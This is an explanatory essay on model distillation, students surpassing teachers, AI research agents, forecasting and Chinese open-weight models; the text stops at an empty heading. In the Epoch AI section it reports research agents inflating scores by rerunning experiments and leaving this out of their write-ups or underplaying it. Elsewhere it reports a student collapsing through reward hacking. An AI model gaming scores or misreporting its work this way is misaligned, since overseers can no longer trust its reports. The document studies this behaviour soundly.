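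Quick voting may be part of the reason. Surge AI, which has an interest in the question because it sells human evaluation, argues that LMArena users often vote after a few seconds, which favours confident prose and polished formatting. Its example of an inconsistency that quick readers can miss is a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. Surge AI uses expert creative writers who read more slowly for its own leaderboard.

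To show that a student had surpassed its teacher at fiction, a developer would need skilled readers who don't know which model wrote which story. They should read at least a dozen stories by each model, because a student that has learned one good trick can look excellent in a single comparison. Only the greetings experiment comes close to showing that people rate a judge-trained model above much larger ones, and greetings are so short that one good trick may be enough.

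### Does practice on checkable tasks improve writing?

If the Kimi Team's claim about its critic is true, better checkers for mathematics and code could indirectly help student models write fiction, by making them better judges of their own stories. But Moonshot did not publish a comparison between K2 and an otherwise identical version whose critic stayed fixed. K2's high writing scores are compatible with the claim, but better books in its training data could also explain them.

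The independent evidence does not suggest a strong effect. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student of R1 was strong at mathematics, and about three quarters of its training examples were reasoning problems. When Rajendhran and colleagues tested it on fiction, it scored 0.2 on Story Quality, while the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B scored 36.1. It came 13th of 15 in their pairwise comparison on held-out prompts. This result shows that a student can inherit a great deal of mathematical skill and still write badly. It doesn't show that reasoning practice is useless for writing, because the model is older than most of the others and nobody had trained it specifically to write stories.

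Dbreunig's *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* points to a similar pattern in OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. It was far better than its predecessors at mathematics and code, but its scores in English language and literature were close to those of models without reasoning training. On Mazur's April 2026 leaderboard, Grok 4.20 came last even with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 was rated somewhat higher with more reasoning effort, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

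NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored more than 15 points higher in creative writing than another model with the same base. But its training was not limited to checkable tasks, so the gain can't be credited to those tasks or treated as a counterexample.

A critic trained on code may help with some parts of writing more than others. Tracking whether a character is sitting in a booth or on a chair is similar to tracking a variable in a program, so a critic that has learned to catch contradictions in code might also catch them in a story. It is harder to see how training on code would help it recognize too many ornate metaphors or too neat an ending. Mazur found both faults in K2's stories, although he considered them well constructed.

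Skill doesn't fully carry over even between kinds of writing. After training only on stories, the POLARIS student did best at closely related tasks such as fan fiction and character design and was weaker at biography and book reviews.

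## The teacher as grader

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some, Claude wrote out step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek could use as training text. In others, Claude scored answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek could use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's exchanges make up about 1% of the 16 million that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together. Anthropic mentions grading only in DeepSeek's case.

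Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 samples are "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4. He thought a small team was probably experimenting with rubrics, and that Claude's grades were very unlikely to have fed directly into a reinforcement learning run. He took the other two companies' use more seriously, estimating it at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the supervised training data of Olmo 3, an open model he worked on.

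China's government has rejected such allegations in general. Chen and Li (2026) quote a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use. Anthropic has since tightened its defences, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now collect around 90 to 99 percent less data.

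Lambert is probably right that the volume was too small for direct use. With 16 attempts per question, 150,000 verdicts would cover about 9,400 questions once, and only some of the exchanges involved grading. But a developer can train a reward model on a fixed set of verdicts and then use that model without limit. NVIDIA trained its reward model for Nemotron-Cascade on 82,000 pairs of responses, and the stage that used it produced most of that student's gain in contest programming. So the low volume doesn't rule out a useful effect, although Anthropic does not claim that DeepSeek trained a reward model this way.

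### What borrowed verdicts change

A student that imitates its teacher learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, but if the teacher only grades, the student learns from the best of its own. Some of those may be better than anything the teacher would write. QED-Nano, the small student trained to write proofs, learned this way and scored higher than its grader on one test. Kimi K2 graded its own writing, so it needed no separate teacher for that.

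Grading also suits the way developers now train their strongest models. Lambert points out that distillation has become harder because large-scale reinforcement learning needs text written by the student itself, which another model's answers can't replace. Another model's grades on that text can still be useful.

The student can learn only the distinctions that the teacher draws. Suppose the teacher gives 8 out of 10 both to a sound medical answer and to one with a slightly wrong dose. Training then gives the student no reason to prefer the sound one. If the teacher gives the wrong answer 9 because it sounds more confident, the student learns to be confidently wrong, and more training makes this worse, as it does with any systematic error in a judge. The student must also write good answers some of the time before the teacher's grades can help it, which is known as the cold start problem.

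#### Training on verdicts without answer keys

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well verdicts can replace an answer key. The main student was Galactica-125M, a very small older model that solved grade-school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. The judge, Qwen3-8B, read the problem and the program and answered yes or no to whether the program was correct. It did not run the program or write a solution of its own. The reward was

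reward = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

with anything below 0.35 set to zero. When the researchers gave the judge one right and one wrong program for each of 200 problems, it scored the right one higher 88% of the time.

They had answers for 7,356 training problems and could use only the judge on a further set of about 385,000. The last two rows use a second judge, a model already trained to pick out correct solutions to the same kind of problem.

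| Reward | Training problems | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before reinforcement learning) | – | 21.8% |
| Answer key | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| Judge | 7,356 | 29.2% |
| Judge | 385,000 | 33.1% |
| Answer key | 385,000 | 36.0% |
| Judge, plus answer key on the small set | Both sets | 35.1% |
| Two judges | 385,000 | 40.7% |
| Two judges, plus answer key on the small set | Both sets | 40.1% |

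On the same problems, the judge was slightly worse than the answer key, but it could grade 50 times as many problems, which more than made up for its mistakes. Adding the answer key to one judge gained two points, but adding it to two judges gained nothing, perhaps because the second judge had already been trained on the key to these problems. The 40.7% in the table therefore doesn't show the effect of training without answers alone, and all of the students had also imitated worked solutions first.

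The answer key mattered more for a different student, CodeGen-350M. When trained on the judge's verdicts alone, it collapsed, which Shen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Here too, adding a small amount of checking against the answer key kept training stable, and the student reached 31.0%, compared with 26.9% when trained on the key alone.

None of these students came near their judge's level. The experiment shows that a teacher's verdicts can largely replace an answer key in simple mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether those verdicts can help a student surpass its teacher.

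### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the single verdict on a student's answer with a score for every token. To produce the scores, the teacher reads the answer and reports how probable it would have found each token at that point. Training then reduces the distance between the two models, known as the reverse KL divergence:

distance = average, over the student's answers, of the sum over all tokens of (log p_student − log p_teacher)

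If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, that token adds about 2.3 to the sum, and training makes it less probable. If the student gives a token 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, that token subtracts about 0.7, and training makes it more probable. The distance is called "reverse" because it is averaged over the student's text, whereas ordinary imitation uses the teacher's.

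Lu compares on-policy distillation to a chess coach who grades every move a novice makes. If a student writes 16 answers of 2,000 tokens each, RLVR gives it 16 scores, one per answer, and on-policy distillation gives it 32,000, one per token. Scoring is also fast, because a model reads a finished answer much faster than it writes one. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) notes that a student can reach its teacher's accuracy roughly ten times faster with on-policy distillation than with RLVR. In one of the paper's runs, the teacher's processors were on average only 9.8% busy, because they spent most of the time waiting for the student to finish writing.

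A follower usually can't use this method with a leading closed model as the teacher, because the method requires the teacher's token probabilities and the companies that sell access to these models don't reveal enough of them. DeepSeek, for example, could ask Claude for grades or text, but for this method it would need to use an open model or one of its own as the teacher.

#### Why the teacher is the limit

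The distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. A student that followed the objective perfectly would therefore become a copy of its teacher. Any difference from the teacher counts as an error, even if it is an improvement.

Suppose a teacher uses algebra on 90% of problems of a certain kind and is nearly always right. A smaller student uses geometry on 70% of them and algebra on the rest. It is right 90% of the time with geometry but only 60% of the time with algebra, so it solves 81% of the problems overall. If training makes it choose algebra as often as the teacher does without improving its algebra, the two models become more alike, but the student's accuracy falls to 63%. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*. A small move towards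 the teacher lowers the student's success rate whenever the teacher tends to favour choices from which the student is less likely to finish correctly.

A student can also learn bad habits from its teacher's scores. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher that scored overlong, repetitive answers highly, although it didn't write that way itself, and a student that learned to produce them.

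Missing knowledge is another limit. In invented tasks from *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned to carry out a new procedure correctly more than 95% of the time. When the answers depended on facts the students had not learned, they never got more than about 30% right, because they couldn't tell the right digits from the wrong ones. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that small students' gains came from problems they could already solve in some attempts. Their success rate with a single attempt after distillation was always lower than with many attempts before it.

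Students sometimes surpass their teachers before training turns them into copies. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports this in multi-step agent tasks, where a smaller and initially weaker student substantially outperformed its teacher partway through training, then got worse as training continued. At first, distillation mostly corrected the student's weak decisions. Later, it mostly eroded successful choices that the teacher rated poorly. When the researchers protected those choices, the student kept its lead, which reached 20 points in the best case. Developers can only do this if they know which attempts succeeded.

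### Trusting the teacher only where it is right

A developer can use a checker to find out where the teacher is reliable. The AllSpark team has the teacher answer each training question three times. If at least two answers pass the checker, the student learns that question from the teacher, token by token. Otherwise the student ignores the teacher and learns from the checker's results on its own attempts, as in RLVR. A teacher that solves a question 80% of the time passes this test about 90% of the time, and one that solves it 20% of the time passes about 10% of the time.

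The teacher's confidence would be a poor substitute for the checker. In programming, its confidence was no better than chance at separating questions the teacher usually solved from the rest. On programming questions the teacher solved less than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time.

The team tested the method in mathematics, programming and instruction following, with students of 4 and 35 billion parameters. Each teacher was a copy of the student's starting model that had already gone through reinforcement learning in one domain. The method beat plain distillation on average in every domain and at both sizes. Students outscored their teachers in 7 of 14 comparisons, compared with 2 of 14 under plain distillation. In one, the larger student scored 64.0 on LiveCodeBench, while its teacher scored 62.7 and the plainly distilled student 60.2. Averaged over all the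 tests, though, the students scored about a point below their teachers. Where the gate allows the teacher's signal, the student is still trained to copy the teacher.

There is some evidence that teachers' wrong answers do less harm than this design assumes. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared training on problems that the teachers solved with training on problems that they failed. The failed problems worked as well, and even slightly better. A solution can apparently teach good reasoning habits even if its final answer is wrong. This may be why the AllSpark team's strictest gate, which required five correct answers out of five, did worse than plain distillation on one test. It may have rejected too much useful advice from the teacher.

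Other methods apply the checker to the student's answers and keep more of the teacher's feedback. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker's results to decide when to trust the teacher's token probabilities. Xu and colleagues keep all the feedback, but give less weight to negative feedback on tokens in correct answers and to positive feedback on tokens in incorrect ones. In mathematics, a student the same size as its teacher scored 50.8% with this method and 48.4% with plain distillation. The teacher scored 46.4%, so the student surpassed it with either method.

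### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, make a separate claim, that a student can pass its teacher without a checker in its own training. They compare the teacher with a reference model, normally the student before training, and have the student aim for a point further along the same line:

log p_target = log p_teacher + (λ − 1) × (log p_teacher − log p_reference)

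At λ = 1 the target is the teacher, as in plain distillation. At λ = 1.25 the target is a quarter further from the reference model than the teacher is. If reinforcement learning raised a token's probability from 20% in the reference model to 40% in the teacher, the target is about 48%, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The method assumes that what the teacher learned was an improvement and that somewhat more of it would be better. In the main experiments, the teachers had learned from answer keys and program tests, so a checker had still determined the direction of the teachers' changes.

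A student the same size as its teacher scored 48.0 to the teacher's 46.0 in mathematics, and 62.1 to 61.2 in programming. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so extra training alone doesn't explain the student's lead. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall.

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, add a checker to this method. For each question they calculate c, the correlation between the checker's verdicts on the student's attempts and the teacher's preference among them, and replace λ − 1 in the formula with 0.25 × c. The target then moves beyond the teacher if the teacher prefers the correct attempts, and back towards the reference model, by at most a quarter of the way, if it prefers the wrong ones. The correlation is undefined when a student's attempts are all correct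 or all wrong, which happened on about 65% of questions with their smaller student. In those cases they extrapolate by the full quarter without guidance from the checker.

The table compares these methods. The studies used different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row. The "checked" column gives the result of each study's own method.

| Study and task | Student | Teacher's score | Plain distillation | Extrapolated | Checked |
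|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | Same size | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, programming | Same size | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, mathematics | Same size | 46.4 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, mathematics | Same size | 64.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| *Verify Before You Distill*, three domains | Same size, 4B | 57.6 | 54.6 | – | 56.7 |
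| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 4B, teacher 30B | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, mathematics | 1.7B, teacher 4B | 46.4 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, mathematics | 1.7B, teacher 4B | 64.2 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 53.3 |

Every student that surpassed its teacher was the same size as the teacher, and the teacher had been made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model or a closely related one. Surpassing such a teacher means improving a model somewhat more than one particular training run did, which is much easier than surpassing another company's larger model. In the three studies where the student was smaller, extrapolation helped in two and hurt in one, and the student never matched its teacher.

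Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, so their results don't show that extrapolation can take a student past its teacher in writing or medical advice, where it could well do harm. Their students' answers kept getting longer as λ rose, which may reflect a bias towards length in the reward. If a judge had taught the teacher to write ornate prose, a student that went a quarter further in the same direction would probably write even more ornate prose.

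## Judgment in AI research and in forecasting

Somebody had to think of extrapolating beyond a teacher, test the idea and decide to keep it. Such decisions take judgment about things nobody can check yet. Forecasting does too, for example when someone estimates the chance that a company will go public before March. When March comes, people can check the forecast against what happened. A research project also produces measurements, such as a model's benchmark score after training with a new method, but they don't show whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment was a fair test, or whether the researcher missed a better idea.

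If the usual explanation is right, a student model should be able to surpass its teacher at forecasting, though slowly. In AI research, it should surpass its teacher mainly on the parts of the work that someone has found a way to score.

### Research against a fixed score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) turns one part of AI research into such a task. An AI agent receives a small base model with at most 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark such as AIME 2025 or HealthBench, and 10 hours on one H100 processor. The agent must train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. It may search the web, collect data and choose any training strategy, but it may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or fine-tune a different model.

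In early 2026 the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of these models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Unlike the agents, the developers were not limited to ten hours on one processor. The agents beat the developers' versions in some narrow cases.

A high score here doesn't require a new idea. An agent that is allowed to collect any data can download worked solutions written by a stronger model and train the small model to imitate them, which is ordinary distillation. The agent still has to choose the data and settings, but it can test each choice against the score within hours.

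Another task of this kind is a contest to train a small GPT model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. In an experiment by Prime Intellect, agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed human record was 2,600. The agents were told that a better method existed, which a researcher working on an open question usually doesn't know.

AI help on tasks with a fixed score is improving quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, though the study was only a pilot. However, Fable 5 did much worse when it had to find a new training method by itself.

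### Looking for a new training method

The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments and interpret the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compare the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

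| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| Claude Fable 5, second experiment | Had the paper's text | Below SDPO |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from its training data | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from its training data | Tried SDPO, gave up on it, and finished below it |

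Even Sol's 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye attributed Fable 5's claimed improvement to random noise.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Both agents did this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Owen and Bye arrived at 15% by comparing scores at similar training times and excluding the gains from reruns.

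Rerunning an experiment and keeping the best score can make a useless method look effective, even if the scoring program reports every score correctly. Suppose a new method does nothing, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. A single run will match the baseline on average, but the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above it. Epoch AI could prevent this by requiring the average of several runs. It would be harder to write a program that detects when a supposedly new method is mostly an old one, as happened in both write-ups. The researchers discovered this by reading the agents' reasoning.

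The later models' knowledge of the answer should have removed most of the need for originality, but they still fell short, so they also had difficulty carrying out an idea. Astra got furthest by rebuilding part of SDPO, though its write-up did not mention this. In this test, at least, imitating a published method worked better than searching for a new one. But Epoch AI has tried only one human innovation so far, and a different one might be much easier or harder to find.

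### An open research question

Even Epoch AI's agents knew which score they had to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such target. They gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked some of the papers' authors to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was how language models represent and adopt personas. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works on tables.

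Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs and access to the web. It did all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU servers when they crashed. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

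The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but gave up on them too early. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tested six hand-designed statistics, found that none helped, and concluded that nothing inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

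Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking in the logs and found nothing significant. The agents tended to replace exciting claims with negative results, the opposite of what Epoch AI saw. The models were different, so the comparison is loose, but perhaps Epoch AI's agents behaved differently because they had a numerical target and could inflate their scores.

#### Could an AI reviewer supply the reward?

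Another copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished PDF. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. For example, it criticised the personas paper for studying "hand-picked" traits, as the human reviewer did. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

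Kirgis and colleagues see signs here of a generation-verification gap, which reinforcement learning could exploit. They also point out that this evidence is limited because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, but its Youden's J is zero, so it would be useless as a reward. Measuring J for the actual reviewer would require it to judge good papers too. One of the outside AI reviewers the agents used was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

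Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process had been repeated. A reward model trained on such decisions could average out the random disagreement, but not a preference that most reviewers share, such as one for fashionable topics.

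Cost is another obstacle, because training needs thousands of questions. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. The same number of attempts at just one of these research questions would cost up to $48,000 in model calls, and an expert would then have to read 16 papers.

Two questions are too few for a general conclusion. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the setup less likely.

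The leading companies give a more favourable account of their own models. OpenAI reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. Both claims could be true without contradicting the failed papers. Post-training a model with known methods is more like a PostTrainBench task than an open research question. And a project may involve a hundred small decisions about direction and three that determine whether it succeeds, so we can't learn much from the percentage without knowing which decisions people still make.

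### How an event settles a forecast

Scoring a forecast takes one more step than comparing an answer with a key, because a good forecaster may say 70% and still see the event fail to happen. One common method is to score the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an event really has a 70% chance, the expected score of a forecast p is

0.7 × ln(p) + 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

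This comes to −0.61 for a forecast of 70%, −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%. The forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability, so overconfidence and excessive caution both lower the average score. A single result is very noisy, but the noise is random, so it slows learning without biasing it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

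| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 20 points shrank to almost nothing in about a year. Before that, the bots' relative score had been getting worse while the underlying models improved, so we should be cautious about comparing seasons. The questions change every season, and a few surprising events can move the average a long way.

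The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. If that comes from an ordinary significance test, the standard error is about 3 points, so either the professionals or the bots could really be 6 points ahead. Detecting a true difference of one point would take about 40 times as many questions. Individually, four professionals still outscored every bot, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

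Other comparisons also suggest near-parity. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). However, some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and show the current market price, so a model can do fairly well on them by copying that price.

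In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew his public claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he was already working on forecasting when he made that claim. When he wrote in August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

### Training a student on settled questions

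These contests show that a developer could measure how a student's forecasts compare with its teacher's, although none of them made that comparison. A student could start by imitating the probabilities of a stronger forecaster. A probability carries more information than an outcome because it distinguishes a likely event from a nearly certain one, while an outcome is only yes or no. The student would also copy the teacher's biases, but training on outcomes could then correct them. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to a kind of event that happens 60% of the time. About 100 settled questions of that kind are enough to reveal the error with reasonable confidence, and the student can learn to predict 60%.

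There is little evidence that small models can do this. The company Lightning Rod says that its small forecasting model, Foresight-V4, which runs on a single GPU, performs strongly alongside much bigger models and human superforecasters. This is a company's claim about its own product, and V4 had not yet taken part in the ForecastBench rounds it had been submitted to. The claim also doesn't establish whether V4 had a teacher, let alone whether it surpassed one.

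Forecasts are slow to check. In the spring Metaculus contest, 297 questions resolved in five months, while a mathematics checker can mark a thousand answers in a few seconds. Many forecasts also depend on the same event. The winner of one election may determine the answers to ten questions, which therefore provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions whose answers are already known. But the student may have read about the outcome during pre-training, or a search tool may return an article written afterwards. The reward then reinforces recalling or looking up the answer instead of forecasting it.

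A hypothetical student model can either weigh the evidence or assign 99% confidence to the first outcome it generates. That first outcome is right 60% of the time on new questions and always right on questions whose outcomes the model has seen.

| Habit | Average score if 80% of outcomes are known | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its best guess 60% | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Gives its first thought 99% | −0.38 | −1.85 |

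Training on the leaked questions favours the second habit, which does far worse on new questions. (For simplicity, the first row assumes that the careful student doesn't use its memory at all.) This error is systematic, so adding more questions from the same source won't remove it, whereas it would average out the randomness of events. The safest remedy is to use only questions settled after the student's pre-training data ends, and to keep later articles out of its searches. That leaves a few months of usable history for a recent model, so the developer must again wait for new events.

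Outcomes provide an accurate but slow check on forecasts. A student could plausibly surpass its teacher at short-term questions that come up in large numbers, such as next week's prices. For events that are rare or decades away, both student and teacher have few outcomes to learn from.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. All three also co-wrote the study with the two rejected papers, so that study and their argument are not independent evidence.

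Those results show a large gap in 2026, but not whether it is growing, because nobody ran the same test on earlier models. Those models would presumably have failed too.

The best evidence against the claim is *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), for which Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. The tasks differed, so we can't measure the improvement exactly, but performance on open-ended work has clearly improved. Forecasting has improved too, although forecasts can eventually be checked against events, so Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably count it as verifiable.

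Whether the gap has grown also depends on how it is measured. If models went from 60% to 95% on a set of contest problems while going from 0% to 65% on office tasks, the gap would have halved, from 60 points to 30. But a contest score can't rise above 100%, and the same models have since solved open problems in mathematics. Measured by the hardest task they can do, the gap may well have widened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's fourth-quarter capability update that progress in research ability is becoming harder to track. On present evidence, it is safer to say that the gap is large than that it is growing.

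Leading models face this limit as much as followers do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A follower that distils one of those two can acquire its skill at running experiments, but also its tendency to give up on a good hypothesis after five hours. To overcome that tendency, both the leader and the follower need examples or verdicts from people with better research judgment.

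## Chinese open-weight models, measured domain by domain

The best-known followers are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose strongest models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. If the usual explanation holds for commercial models, followers should match or beat the leaders in domains where a program can check the answer, and trail them elsewhere.

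Outsiders know only part of what these models learned and from which teachers. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP, Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies were behind at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai isn't among the four, and DeepSeek accounts for only a tiny share of the exchanges. SCSP accepts that benchmarks can't separate Chinese engineering from gains through distillation. The comparisons below therefore show where followers trail the leaders, but not what distillation caused. Most of them also compare a follower with a model that may never have been its teacher.

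### How CAISI compares models

The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI downloads a follower's weights, runs the model on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and checks that it can reproduce a score the developer has published. It controls the agent software and token budgets to make the results comparable. CAISI isn't neutral, because the government has asked it to help advance American leadership in AI, but it commits to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which limits how far it could favour American models.

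To combine the results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a single ability, each task has a single difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. With a 460-point difference, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so if V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

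This model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. A follower that matches the leader in mathematics but is more than a year behind in software could get the same score as one that is eight months behind in everything. To test the usual explanation, we need separate results for each domain.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The table shows the share of each test that the models got right. It leaves out cyber, where V4 Pro also trails by a wide margin. The first three tests use math contest problems. FrontierScience has short-answer science olympiad questions, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that are not public.

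| Test | What decides the score | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Answer key | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Answer key | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Answer key | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA | Answer key | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Judge model with answer key | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
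| PortBench | Hidden tests | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Answer key | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro is within three points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. It is 33 or 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on the last two tests.

PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark, and CAISI has not published the tasks. The model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. A simple task of this kind would be to translate a Python program that counts the words in a file into Rust. The score is the largest share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

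Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in another company's model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | +1.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.3 | −1.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | +2.1 |
| GPQA | 91.4 | 90.9 | +0.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | −5.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | −11.8 |
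| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | −19.0 |

The two models score about the same in mathematics. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for those tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than any mathematics gap in the table. The PortBench gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A program can score nearly everything in both tables, so the difference between checkable and uncheckable work doesn't explain these gaps. Porting software should be unusually easy to practise, because the original tool produces the right output for any input. A developer can generate as many tests as it likes by running the old and new versions side by side. If an accurate checker were enough, PortBench would be a good place for a follower to catch up.

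### Why the gaps differ so much

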